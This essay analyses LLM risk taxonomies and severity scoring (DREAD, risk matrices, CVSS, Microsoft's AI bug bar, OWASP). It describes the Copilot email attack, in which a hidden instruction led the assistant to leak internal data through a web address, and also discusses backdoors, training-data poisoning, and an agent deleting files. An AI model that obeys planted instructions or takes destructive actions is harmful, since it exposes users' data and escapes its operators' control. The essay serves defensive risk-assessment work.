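| Internal | Limits of ability and transparency | Answers beyond the model's ability; answers without sources or reasons |
| Internal | Privacy and sensitive information | Leaks of personal data; trade secrets; controlled information |
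| Application | Contamination of training | Poisoned data; backdoors; altered weights; poisoned fine-tuning |
| Application | Adversarial examples | Attacks with full knowledge of the model; attacks by queries alone; attacks that work on many models |
| Application | Prompt manipulation | Exceeding permissions; assumed roles; gradual persuasion; instructions hidden in other material |
| Application | Abuse of the service | Overloading; prohibited deployment; infringement of intellectual property |
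| Application | Theft of information | Probing safeguards; copying the model; finding out whether a record was in the training data; reconstructing that data |

The grouping was bottom-up, but probably not independent of the theory. The card already has a field for the dimension, as the DAN example shows, so someone had recorded "internal" or "application" before the grouping began. The researchers compared the description and the trigger, among other fields, but don't list them all. Even if they left out the dimension, the trigger would have given them much of the same information.

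The attack side is also divided much more finely, into 18 types against 10, though the two sides have almost the same number of cases. Some of those divisions matter more to researchers than to a company with a product to protect. The three types of adversarial example (small changes to an input that mislead a model) overlap. For example, an attack that needs only queries and works on many models belongs to two types. A search for highly cited conference papers with the words "attack" and "vulnerability" would tend to find such distinctions.

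A few placements break the scheme's own rule. Intellectual property infringement is on the attack side, but the grading table in Jia and colleagues includes training a model on protected work without permission, which the developer does. Privacy appears on both sides. A chatbot revealing a medical record by accident is an internal risk, while someone extracting the same record on purpose is an application risk. This follows the rule, but a hospital's data protection officer would want to see both together.

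The scheme covers part of the nurse's problem, since one internal type is a model that takes on a task beyond its ability and does not admit its limits. An assessor who files the case there will look for a fault in the model's answers and may not ask who gave the nurse the tool or what training came with it.

### How strong is the validation?

The team tested the card-filling process on 100 cases and reported Cohen's kappa, a measure of how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

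κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa was 0.74 when people did all the labelling and 0.89 with the joint process. If there were two labels, each used half the time, chance agreement would be 50 per cent, and the two kappas would correspond to agreement on 87 and 94.5 per cent of cases.

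That is a real improvement in consistency, but it may not make the labels more accurate. People who start from the same draft will agree whenever they leave it unchanged, even if it is wrong, whereas people who label a case from scratch have to reach the same answer separately. Testing accuracy would require a set of cases with answers agreed in advance, and Jia and colleagues do not describe one. They also do not say which raters the kappa compares. Cohen's kappa compares two raters, but the process uses six models and three experts.

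For the classification itself, three more experts applied the scheme to seven AI applications already in use, drawing on incident records, press reports and observation. They rated it on nine points. The text reports that the scheme covered more than 85 per cent of risks and classified more than 87 per cent correctly. The results table in the version that the journal first put online gives a different picture:

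| Measure | Score | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of risks | 4.2 out of 5 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of classification | 4.3 out of 5 | 0.87 |
| Clarity of boundaries | 3.9 out of 5 | 0.80 |
| Fit with different settings | 3.8 out of 5 | 0.78 |

The two percentages match the agreement column. The scores convert to 84 and 86 per cent, which are below the reported 85 and 87. Most likely, someone read the wrong column, and "over 87 per cent accuracy" means that the experts largely agreed with one another in giving 4.3 out of 5. The figures could instead come from a separate count of correctly classified risks, but Jia and colleagues do not give one. The final version, in the journal's second issue of 2026, still has both percentages.

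The remaining evidence is a favourable opinion from three people about seven applications. It has some value because they had not built the scheme. But nobody asked them to sort the same material with a rival scheme, so their scores cannot show whether two dimensions work better than four modules or seven domains. The MIT taxonomies are even less well tested. Slattery and colleagues say they have not tested whether outsiders can use them reliably, and a single person coded each risk, with discussion where needed.

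### What the choice of cases does to the categories

A group can form only if the collection contains enough cases of its kind, so the way cases are collected affects which groups appear. Entries in the AI Incident Database come mostly from news reports. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that journalists favour surprising and controversial stories, that only a small fraction of reported incidents reaches the database, and that the reports are almost all in English. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) adds that dramatic events are over-represented and slow, widespread harms under-represented. For example, a chatbot that insults a customer is more likely to make the news than a hospital ward where staff gradually stop checking the doses an AI system suggests. None of the 28 types is over-reliance, although the MIT taxonomy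 gives it its own subdomain.

The people who submit and review incidents also have some influence. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) warns that they classify incidents manually, using their own judgment, and gives three examples that may not count as AI incidents under some definitions. The database also covers all kinds of AI. The same paper counted 39 incidents involving Tesla and 36 involving Facebook, so anyone looking for language model cases has to decide which entries qualify.

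Entries also do not correspond one-to-one with harms. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but estimated that the 12 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances. Six of the 12 were about individual people, three were about safety tests, and three summarized a wider problem, including one based on OpenAI's own figures on its users. Making a card for each entry would give all 12 the same weight, regardless of how many instances each represents.

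The split of 255 to 268 therefore does not show that internal failures and attacks are about equally common. It probably reflects how much researchers and journalists write about each. Jia and colleagues describe internal risks as frequent and attacks as rare but more harmful. The MIT figures, in which 62 per cent of the risks arise after deployment and 13 per cent before it, are likewise shares of the risks that authors have listed. Slattery and colleagues did not try to record how likely or severe any risk is.

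Of the 523 cases, 210 come from the United States, 143 from China, 93 from the European Union and 77 from elsewhere. This mix is a strength of the study, as it is probably broader than an English-language news database alone would provide. (The MIT team excluded documents that were not in English, so its collection would not have included a Chinese paper like this one.) But only 77 cases represent Africa, Latin America, the rest of Asia and countries such as Britain and Canada combined. A failure that occurs mainly in languages with little training data could easily be too rare in the collection to form a group.

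Internet technology accounts for 41.2 per cent of the cases, finance for 18.7 per cent, education and medicine together for 15.9 per cent, and public services for 12.8 per cent. All other industries make up the remaining 11.4 per cent, or about 60 cases. An electricity company that adopts the nine categories is therefore relying on a list drawn largely from search engines, chatbots and banks. Hallucination and prompt manipulation will surely occur at the company too, but the list may omit risks specific to running a power grid.

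The collection stops in December 2024, before agents came into wide use, although one related case on the DAN card has a number that looks like a date in February 2025, so the limit may not have been strict. The attack on Copilot became public in 2025 and still fits, because hidden instructions were already a known type. An agent that deletes a company's files while trying to carry out an ordinary request fits less well. The risk is internal because nobody attacked the agent, but the internal types describe false, biased, overconfident or indiscreet text, and here the harm comes from an action. The experts can add headings, which could fix this if someone supplies newer cases. Starting from the literature would not have helped much with risks from interacting agents, which only 7 per cent of the frameworks in the MIT collection mention.

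## How is a risk turned into a grade?

After classifying a wrong drug interval as a hallucination, a hospital still has to decide how much to worry about it. To grade a risk, an assessor judges how bad the harm could be and how likely it is, then combines the two judgments. Jia and colleagues do this with two older tools, the risk matrix and DREAD. Many industries use the risk matrix. DREAD is a method for scoring software flaws that Microsoft developed in the early 2000s and later largely abandoned.

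### The risk matrix

A risk matrix is a table with levels of impact along one side and levels of likelihood along the other. The assessor picks a row and a column, and the cell where they meet holds the grade. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) criticises risk matrices but acknowledges that they are simple, that their traffic-light colours are easy to read, and that people turn to them when data are scarce. Data are scarce for an organisation installing a new chatbot, since it has no record of the chatbot's failures.

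Jia and colleagues' overview diagram has four levels on each side, with impact running up to "catastrophic" and likelihood down to "rare". The table they grade with has three:

| Impact | Frequent (above 7, up to 9) | Possible (above 3, up to 7) | Occasional (1 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious (above 7, up to 9) | High | High | Medium |
| Medium (above 3, up to 7) | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Slight (1 to 3) | Low | Low | Low |

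This is the larger table without its catastrophic row and its rare column. The columns for "frequent" and "possible" are identical, so only the boundary at 3 on the likelihood scale can change the grade. Two assessors who disagree only about whether a likelihood is 4 or 8 will reach the same grade.

### DREAD at Microsoft

DREAD stands for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. In the original version, an assessor scores each from 1 to 10 and takes the average. Microsoft's *Threat modeling for drivers*, a guide for people who write the software that connects devices to Windows, applies this to a flaw that lets a program stop a device from responding. Damage scores 8 because the attack interrupts work but destroys no data. Reproducibility scores 10 because the attack succeeds every time, exploitability 7 because it takes some effort to prepare, and affected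 users 10 because it affects every device of that model. Discoverability scores 10 because the guide advises developers to assume that someone will find every flaw. The average is 9, which makes the flaw a high priority.

David LeBlanc, who described DREAD with Michael Howard in the book *Writing Secure Code*, traced it to an effort to make the programming tool Visual Studio more secure. In a 2007 Microsoft blog post, he admitted that it had little academic rigour and objected most to averaging the scores. A nuisance that scores 1 for damage and 10 for everything else averages 8.2, the same as a flaw that does maximum damage but is hard to find, scoring 1 for discoverability and 10 for everything else.

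LeBlanc also could not tell a discoverability of 6 from a 7, so his revised version has only low, medium and high. Severity runs from 1 to 5, with one to three points for damage and up to two more if the attack works reliably or reaches many users. A flaw that is easy to exploit or find then gains up to four points of priority. A well-hidden flaw may gain fewer, but its severity stays the same. LeBlanc offered this as a personal idea that Microsoft hardly used, and in *DREAD and the PHB* (2007) he advised giving managers a paragraph of explanation instead of a score.

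Adam Shostack, who was in charge of threat modelling in Microsoft's secure development process, was harsher. His *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (2008) objected that DREAD adds numbers without defining their scales, which can make a judgment look like a calculation. In *The DREAD Pirates*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he points out that if a team repairs everything above 6.5, the difference between a 6 and a 7 can decide what it fixes, and raters do not agree on that difference. A flaw's discoverability score can also go from 1 to 10 overnight if someone publishes the flaw. Microsoft needed another ranking for flaws that outsiders reported, and when the two rankings repeatedly disagreed, it moved to a "bug bar".

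A bug bar lists consequences and gives each a severity. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) announced an extension of the company's bug bar to AI. In the current version, Microsoft rates a prompt injection critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data without a click, and important if the user has to click something. An engineer can place the Copilot email flaw on this list without arithmetic. But the list covers only security flaws. Microsoft assigns no severity to harmful or false content when deciding whether to investigate it, so the wrong drug interval would have no grade. Anyone who wants to rank both kinds of problem on one scale, as Jia and colleagues do, needs a more general method.

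Microsoft's use of DREAD has declined, but according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Microsoft DREAD Threat Classification* (2026), a course chapter, various companies and government bodies still use it. *Securing educational LLMs* applies DREAD to fifty attacks on language models in education.

### Two scores from five

Jia and colleagues keep the five factors but score them from 1 to 9 and combine them into two numbers instead of one:

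impact = 0.6 × damage + 0.4 × affected users

likelihood = 0.4 × reproducibility + 0.4 × exploitability + 0.2 × discoverability

The assessor then looks up the two results in the three-by-three table. This largely answers LeBlanc's main complaint, because a nuisance with the lowest damage score can no longer get a grade above medium, however easy it is to cause and however many people it affects. The researchers also describe what the scores mean:

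| Factor | High (above 7, up to 9) | Medium (above 3, up to 7) | Low (1 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | Severe, irreversible or widespread | Significant; containable but costly to repair | Slight, local or easy to repair |
| Reproducibility | Easy to reproduce reliably | Reproducible under certain conditions | Hard to reproduce reliably |
| Exploitability | Any ordinary user can do it | Needs specialist knowledge | Needs expert skill or large resources |
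| Affected users | Most users, or key groups | A particular, fairly large group | Isolated individuals |
| Discoverability | Shows itself in ordinary use | Takes an audit or specialist knowledge to find | Ordinary methods rarely reach it |

These descriptions partly address Shostack's objection about undefined scales. They help an assessor choose between medium and high damage, but not between an 8 and a 9.

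Jia and colleagues count reproducibility towards likelihood, whereas LeBlanc counted it towards severity. Counting it towards likelihood seems better for language models. A model can answer the same question correctly one day and incorrectly the next, and an error that appears once in fifty attempts will hurt people less often than one that appears every time.

### Where the weights come from

The weights come from the analytic hierarchy process, in which experts compare the factors two at a time. This is easier than deciding directly how much each factor should count. For each pair, the experts say how many times more important one factor is than the other, on a scale from 1 (equal importance) to 9. Cai (2026), in *Research on the identification and evaluation system of network security risks*, uses the same process to evaluate the security of models that handle images and sound as well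 as text.

The experts made only one comparison for impact, judging damage 1.5 times as important as the number of affected users. Since the two weights must add up to 1, damage has a weight of 0.6 and the number of affected users has a weight of 0.4.

Three comparisons for likelihood fill this table. Each entry gives the importance of the row factor relative to the column factor.

| | Reproducibility | Exploitability | Discoverability |
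|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Exploitability | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Discoverability | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The columns add up to 2.5, 2.5 and 5. Dividing every entry by its column's total gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 in each column, and those are the weights.

Experts can contradict themselves in such comparisons, for instance by rating A above B, B above C and C above A. The method therefore includes a test, the consistency ratio:

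CR = [(λ − *n*) / (*n* − 1)] / RI

Here *n* is the number of factors, λ is the largest eigenvalue of the comparison table (it equals *n* when the comparisons agree perfectly and exceeds *n* otherwise), and RI is the average result for randomly filled tables of the same size. By convention, a ratio below 0.1 is acceptable. Jia and colleagues report ratios below 0.1 and conclude that the experts' judgments were highly logical.

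Passing the test is uninformative for impact, because a single comparison has nothing to contradict. λ is always 2, and the experts would also have passed if they had called damage nine times as important. For likelihood, the test is slightly informative. The experts judged reproducibility and exploitability each twice as important as discoverability, so they should have judged the two equally important, and they did. Their judgments were therefore coherent, but they could still be mistaken. Jia and colleagues do not report how many experts took part or try other weights to see which grades would change.

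### Grading wrong drug advice

The one grade that Jia and colleagues calculate in full concerns the search-engine chatbot that answered questions about common drugs. Their scores and reasons are these:

| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | 9 | Some answers could cause severe harm or death |
| Reproducibility | 7 | The errors are systematic, although the wording varies |
| Exploitability | 8 | Any patient can run into them by asking an ordinary question |
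| Affected users | 9 | Everyone who looks up health information online |
| Discoverability | 6 | The answers sound professional, so patients rarely notice mistakes |

Impact is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 9 = 9, which is rated serious. Likelihood is 0.4 × 7 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.2, which is rated frequent. Together, these ratings give the risk a grade of high.

The evidence behind the damage score is weaker than their account suggests. They write that only 54 per cent of 500 answers agreed with scientific consensus, and that 22 per cent could cause severe harm or death. In the original study, *Artificial intelligence-powered chatbots in search engines* (2024), Andrikyan, Sametinger and colleagues collected 500 answers from Microsoft's Bing chatbot in April 2023, but the seven experts who judged harm saw only 20 of them. Three of the researchers had picked those 20 because they were inaccurate, incomplete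 or possibly dangerous. Both percentages refer to this selection. Across the answers whose accuracy the team could measure, the median accuracy was 100 per cent and the mean 88.7 per cent.

If none of the other 480 answers was dangerous, the share of all answers that could cause severe harm would be about 0.9 per cent, not 22 per cent. The true share may be higher, since no expert rated those 480 for harm, but a selection of the worst answers cannot show how often a patient would receive one.

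Correcting the mistake does not change the grade. One very dangerous answer is enough to justify a damage score of 9, and even if reproducibility fell from 7 to 1, likelihood would be 4.8, still above the boundary at 3. This result may be justified, since Andrikyan and colleagues argue that patients ask so many questions that even a small chance of a harmful answer could become a substantial clinical problem. But an assessor using the formula would give the same grade to a chatbot that endangers one patient in five and to one that endangers one in a hundred, and a hospital choosing between them would want to know the difference. DREAD was designed for flaws that attackers exploit. An assessor needs an error rate to grade mistakes that occur without an attacker, and reproducibility is only a rough substitute.

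The weight on affected users can also pull a grade too low. Suppose a chatbot gives potentially fatal advice about a drug that few people take, and the error scores 9 for damage and 3 for affected users. Its impact is 6.6, which counts as medium, so its grade cannot rise above medium however often it occurs. Yet Jia and colleagues list serious medical errors as an example of high risk. A fault that scores only 6 for damage but affects every user has an impact of 7.2 and can be graded high. Shostack raised a similar doubt about DREAD when he asked whether a flaw that lets an attacker run code matters less in Flight Simulator than in Word.

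### Grading a hidden backdoor

A backdoor in a model's weights gives stranger results. One that scores 9 for both damage and affected users has an impact of 9. Its reproducibility is 3 because testers who do not know the trigger rarely see the behaviour, and its exploitability is 2 because an attacker needs access to the training process. Its likelihood is then 2 plus a fifth of the discoverability score.

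| Discoverability | Likelihood | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | Medium |
| 5 | 3.0 | Medium |
| 6 | 3.2 | High |
| 9 | 3.8 | High |

Jia and colleagues give the worse grade to the backdoor that is easier to find. This contradicts the rest of the paper, where they treat concealment as making a risk worse. They call contaminated training a highly concealed, high-risk category, and they grade information theft high when an attacker can systematically access core secrets unnoticed.

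The trouble is that "discoverability" has two meanings. In Microsoft's version, it means how easily an attacker can find a flaw, and an attack is more likely when the flaw is easy to find. In Jia and colleagues' scoring descriptions, it means how easily the problem is noticed in ordinary use or an audit, and noticing it mostly helps the defender. The person who planted a backdoor already knows where it is, so a low score means only that the victim is unlikely to find it.

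Reproducibility has the same ambiguity. LeBlanc defined it as how reliably an attack works once someone sets it off. By that definition, a backdoor that works whenever the attacker supplies the trigger scores 9. This raises likelihood to 4.6 and the grade to high, even with discoverability at 1. Two assessors who agree on every fact about the backdoor could therefore grade it differently if they interpret reproducibility differently.

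The simplest fix, from Microsoft's driver guide, is to give every flaw the top score for discoverability. The backdoor is then high risk whether or not it is well hidden. A more informative fix would add a separate score for how hard the problem is for the defender to detect, and a high score would make the grade worse.

### Cox's case against risk matrices

Jia and colleagues cite a 2008 article by the risk analyst Tony Cox when they introduce the matrix, which is odd because that article is the best-known attack on risk matrices. Julian Talbot (2018), who defends matrices, summarises its main findings. A matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different size and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. It is also a poor guide to spending, because the best use of a safety budget depends on more than the category a risk falls into. Talbot quotes Cox as saying that a typical matrix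 may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

Both faults in rating appear in the three-by-three table if the size of a risk is its impact multiplied by its likelihood. A risk with impact 7.2 and likelihood 3.2 comes to 23, and one with 9 for both comes to 81, but both are high. For a reversed ranking, take two faults with a damage score of 6:

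| | Affected users | Impact | Likelihood | Product | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault A, hard to trigger | 9 | 7.2 | 3.2 | 23 | High |
| Fault B, trivially easy to trigger | 8 | 6.8 | 9 | 61 | Medium |

Fault B is the bigger problem on almost any view, but it gets the lower grade because a one-point difference on one factor moved it across a grade boundary.

Cox showed that a risk matrix can do worse than ranking risks at random when the likely risks are mild and the severe ones rare, as the management blog Eight to Late (2009) explains. Suppose a matrix scores impact and likelihood from 0 to 1, and rates a risk low if both are below one half and medium if only one is. Suppose also that likelihood always equals 0.75 minus impact. A risk with impact 0.4 then has likelihood 0.35 and a product of 0.14, and the matrix rates it low. A risk with impact 0.65 has likelihood 0.10 and a product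 of only 0.065, but the matrix rates it medium. The matrix ranks every pair of one low and one medium risk the wrong way round, whereas random ranking would get half of them right on average.

For language models, Jia and colleagues describe internal risks as frequent but milder and attacks as rare but severe. If they are right, ranking both kinds in one matrix is close to the case in which Cox found matrices least reliable.

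Even Cox granted, in a passage that Wolters Kluwer quotes, that matrices can be very useful when severe risks are also the likely ones. Talbot, who defends matrices, accepts that they mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them, but objects that Cox's article uses poorly defined levels of consequence and likelihood. On this view, organisations should write better definitions and train assessors. That would reduce disagreement between assessors, but a broad category could still contain very unequal risks.

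A better defence of the Guangzhou scheme is that nobody should multiply its scores, because they are ordinal, meaning they rank things without measuring the distance between them. If a damage score of 9 stands for deaths and 3 for a brief inconvenience, the real difference is far more than threefold, and a table that ranks rare deaths above constant inconvenience may be right. This explains some apparent errors, but not the one in the comparison between faults A and B, which have the same damage score and almost the same number of affected users. It also undermines the formulas, because a weighted average makes sense only if the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 8 to 9.

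Such a table is best used for a first sort of the risks. If an organisation records the five scores next to each grade, it can see which risks fall close to a boundary between grades and review them before deciding where to spend its money.

### Why catastrophic risk gets no score

The top score of 9 represents the worst outcome that Jia and colleagues consider foreseeable and manageable with present technology. They argue that language models still run in controlled settings, so three grades match the risks people have observed. They describe catastrophic risks as having a very low probability and an extreme impact, and as arising through long chains of causes that involve other systems. They want specialists to assess these risks separately, in the particular setting, and regard the task as beyond ordinary regulation.

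It is reasonable to leave catastrophic risks out of the table. Any risk with a likelihood of 3 or less can get at most a medium grade, which is clearly too low for a small chance of an enormous disaster. Experts also have no record of past cases from which to score the likelihood. Some AI developers instead use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. These don't require an estimate of how likely a disaster is.

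Jia and colleagues give no such trigger for the separate review, and they do not say who would decide to move a case out of the ordinary table. Without a rule, an assessor with a three-grade form will probably pick a grade instead of sending the case to review. The assumption of a controlled setting is also much safer for a chatbot that only writes text than for an agent that can operate equipment or move money.

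### From grade to safeguard

Jia and colleagues match safeguards to grades for every group of risks, not only for unreliable answers and attacks through a model's input. For the other groups they recommend these:

| Group | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Hiring, credit: correct the data, build fairness limits into the algorithm, audit the output | General chat: training on human feedback | Specialist fields: prevent particular abuses |
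| Privacy | Health records: strong techniques such as differential privacy, which adds noise to hide any one person's data | Ordinary user data: legal compliance and standard masking | No personal data handled: stop accidental disclosure about third parties |
| Contaminated training | Critical infrastructure: full review of the model's origin, data and components, with integrity checks | Standard checks on data sources and software components | Version control and basic data cleaning |
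| Abuse of the service, theft of information | Essential business: constant monitoring for unusual patterns of use | An emergency response plan | None listed |

They also recommend watermarks or similar marks of identity for every model offered to outsiders, so that its owner can trace a stolen copy.

The table is based mostly on where a model is used and little on the formula. This makes the advice easy to follow, since a hospital can find its row without calculating anything, but the recommended safeguard may not match the calculated grade. For example, Jia and colleagues list leaked medical records as high risk but describe such leaks as hard to reproduce and hard to exploit. If both factors score 2, the formula can give a high grade only when discoverability is 8 or 9. They publish no scores for that entry, so a reader cannot tell how they reached the grade. Their text also grades every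 privacy leak as medium or above, but their list of examples grades a leak of someone's hobbies as low.

The choice between table and formula affects how likely an electricity company is to find the hidden backdoor. A company that grades by the setting would treat its model as critical infrastructure and check that nobody had altered it. A company that uses the formula, with discoverability at 1, would get a medium grade and make only the standard checks on data sources and components, which are less likely to find a well-hidden backdoor.

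## How are flaws in language-model applications scored?

When a researcher reports a security flaw in a product, the vendor usually grades it with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rather than a risk matrix. CVSS scores each flaw from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US-based non-profit organisation for security teams, owns and manages it. CVSS was developed for ordinary software, but security teams now also apply it to AI office assistants and agents.

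### How CVSS arrives at a number

The current version, 4.0, begins with five questions about how hard a flaw is to exploit. The security company Rapid7 (2023) lists the possible answers:

| Metric | What the assessor asks | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | From where can the attacker reach the system? | Network, adjacent network, local, physical |
| Attack complexity | Does the attacker have to get round built-in defences? | Low, high |
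| Attack requirements | Does success depend on conditions the attacker doesn't control? | None, present |
| Privileges required | What access must the attacker already have? | None, low, high |
| User interaction | Does another person have to do something? | None, passive, active |

The assessor then rates the damage to confidentiality (keeping information secret), integrity (keeping it correct) and availability (keeping the service running), each as high, low or none. The assessor does this once for the system that contains the flaw and once for any other systems the attack reaches, as Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* sets out. For an agent, the other systems may include mailboxes, calendars and other agents.

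These answers produce the base score. Under FIRST's official specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the base score uses the worst case for how actively attackers are using the flaw and how much the affected system matters. An organisation that has better information can adjust both. For version 4.0, FIRST divided the possible combinations of answers into 270 groups, asked experts to compare their severity, and derived the scores from the resulting order instead of a simple formula. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 to 10 critical.

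In its *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), FIRST warns against using the base score alone to assess risk, because the score leaves out the environment the software runs in. This omission is large for a language model because its danger depends so much on what its builder has connected to it.

### One hidden instruction, two scores

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot is a good test case because two organisations scored it publicly. An attacker could send a user an email containing a hidden instruction. When the user later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with the company's own documents. It then followed the instruction and put internal information into a web address, which the browser loaded automatically, sending the information to the attacker.

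The flaw has the public number CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database both scored it under the older version 3.1 of CVSS. They agreed that the attack arrives over the network, is simple, and needs neither an account nor any action by the user. They disagreed about its effects:

| | Microsoft | National Vulnerability Database |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of confidentiality | High | High |
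| Loss of integrity | Low | None |
| Does the harm spread beyond the flawed component? | Yes | No |
| Exploitability | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Impact | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| Score | 9.3, critical | 7.5, high |

Version 3.1 does have a formula, so the difference is easy to trace. Each answer about exploitability stands for a number, and the formula multiplies them:

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.9

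For impact, a high loss counts as 0.56, a low loss as 0.22 and no loss as 0. The formula combines the losses of confidentiality (*C*), integrity (*I*) and availability (*A*) like this:

combined loss = 1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)

The database's answers give a combined loss of 0.56. The formula multiplies this by 6.42 to get an impact of 3.6, then adds 3.9 to get a score of 7.5. Microsoft's answers give a combined loss of 1 − 0.44 × 0.78, or about 0.66. Microsoft judged that the harm spreads to another component, so a steeper version of the formula applies. It turns 0.66 into an impact of 4.7 and raises the total by 8 per cent, giving (4.7 + 3.9) × 1.08 = 9.3. The judgment that the harm spreads accounts for 1.1 of the 1.8 points between the two scores, and the small loss of integrity accounts for the other 0.7.

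Copilot's access to data accounts for much of both scores. If Copilot had been unable to reach confidential data, Microsoft's ratings on the other metrics would have produced a score of 5.8, which is medium. The database's ratings would have produced 0, because a flaw without impact scores 0 in CVSS. The scores would have been lower even if an attacker had planted the same text and the model had obeyed it just as readily.

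Both organisations also scored the flaw as needing no user interaction. The user did nothing unusual, but did have to ask Copilot a question. If an assessor counted that as interaction, Microsoft's score would fall to 8.2 and the database's to 6.5, each one band lower. Version 4.0 has a middle answer, "passive", for a victim who takes part unknowingly, which seems to fit this case better.

### Where language models break the assumptions

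CVSS suits flaws that behave the same way each time, but a language model may obey a hidden instruction on one attempt and ignore it on the next. Version 4.0 partly allows for this by letting an assessor answer "present" under attack requirements if the attacker may need several tries. However, an attack that works half the time then gets the same answer as one that works once in a thousand tries. A low success rate is less of an obstacle to an attacker who can send a thousand emails at almost no cost, but it can lead the vendor's staff to try a reported attack ten times, see nothing and close the report. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) cites this reliance on probabilistic behaviour as one reason why AI flaws are hard to classify, report and repair.

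A conventional flaw is usually in particular lines of code, which a patch can replace. Microsoft could close the route by which Copilot's data escaped, but no patch removes a model's general tendency to follow instructions in the text it reads, so an attacker can reword the instruction and look for another route. James Wickett, the head of DryRun Security, told Help Net Security in *LLMs are everywhere in your stack and every layer brings new risk* that some teams try to correct a model's behaviour only with better prompts or further training. He recommends treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing the rules in ordinary code around it.

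The missing boundary between instructions and data also makes CVSS hard to apply. The email's author had no account at the victim's company, so the privileges required were "none", yet the instruction took effect with the recipient's permissions. It is also unclear where one system ends and another begins when a model, a search index and a mailbox all contribute to one answer, which is probably why the two assessors disagreed about whether the harm spread. An assessor could also score a single attack as one flaw or as several. For example, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe an attack that starts with a poisoned document, hides its text with unusual characters, exposes the builder's instructions and then uses a tool with too many permissions.

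*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) reports Bahar and Wazan's finding that CVSS 3.1 scores vary too little to separate individual attacks on language models. This is probably because so many of these attacks come over a network from someone without an account or special equipment. Nagaraja and Bahsi still prefer CVSS to DREAD because CVSS is standardised and connects to records of real flaws, but they apply it to whole chains of attack, which they draw as attack-defence trees.

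### What Microsoft's severity list leaves out

A vendor can avoid some of these difficulties by grading consequences directly, as Microsoft does with its bug bar. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote a machine-learning supplement to it, and Microsoft (2023) later announced a fuller classification with three new categories. Inference manipulation covers attacks that change a model's answer to a particular request without altering the model, including the Copilot email. Model manipulation covers attacks that alter the model, such as by poisoning its training data. Inferential information disclosure covers attempts to extract facts about the training data, the weights or the hidden instructions.

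Microsoft uses the list as a guide for sorting reports and also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit. An engineer therefore still has to make a judgment, but about a described consequence rather than whether a component boundary runs through a mailbox.

The three categories cover much of the application side of Jia and colleagues' scheme (contaminated training, adversarial examples, prompt manipulation and theft of information) but almost nothing on the internal side. Microsoft excludes false and harmful content, which makes sense for a security response team whose job is to stop attackers and distribute fixes. CVSS has the same gap, since a chatbot can give the wrong interval between two drugs without any attacker or stolen file. A hospital that looked only at security scores might therefore find no open flaws in a chatbot that regularly gives dangerous advice.

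### The OWASP lists

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, does include false answers in its Top 10 for LLM Applications. OWASP (2026) published the latest edition in August. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the entries in this order:

| 2026 | Entry | What goes wrong | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Text changes the model's behaviour in ways the builder did not intend | 1 |
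| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data leaves through an unauthorised channel | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or independence than its job needs | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | An outside model, connector or software package is unsafe | 3 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Someone plants harmful material in the data | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use runs up costs or stops the service | 10 |
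| 7 | Misinformation | A wrong but credible answer influences a decision or an action | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | The builder's instructions or other hidden text leak out | 7 |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Faults in the document index expose or corrupt what the model retrieves | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Other software acts on the model's output without checking it | 5 |

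The list sorts its entries by different criteria. Prompt injection is a method of attack, sensitive information disclosure is a harm, and excessive agency is a fault in the application's design. The Copilot case fits the first two entries equally well. This matters little in a checklist for developers, but anyone who used the entries to count risks would count some twice. Each rank also applies to a whole kind of flaw, so it cannot replace a grade for a particular flaw.

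Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgment. For 2026 the project also collected 7,714 incidents from public databases of software flaws and AI harms. OWASP's Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the project built software to sort the incidents and that 6,639 had enough detail. The practitioners' vote counted for about 75 per cent of the ranking and the incidents for 25 per cent, according to Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*.

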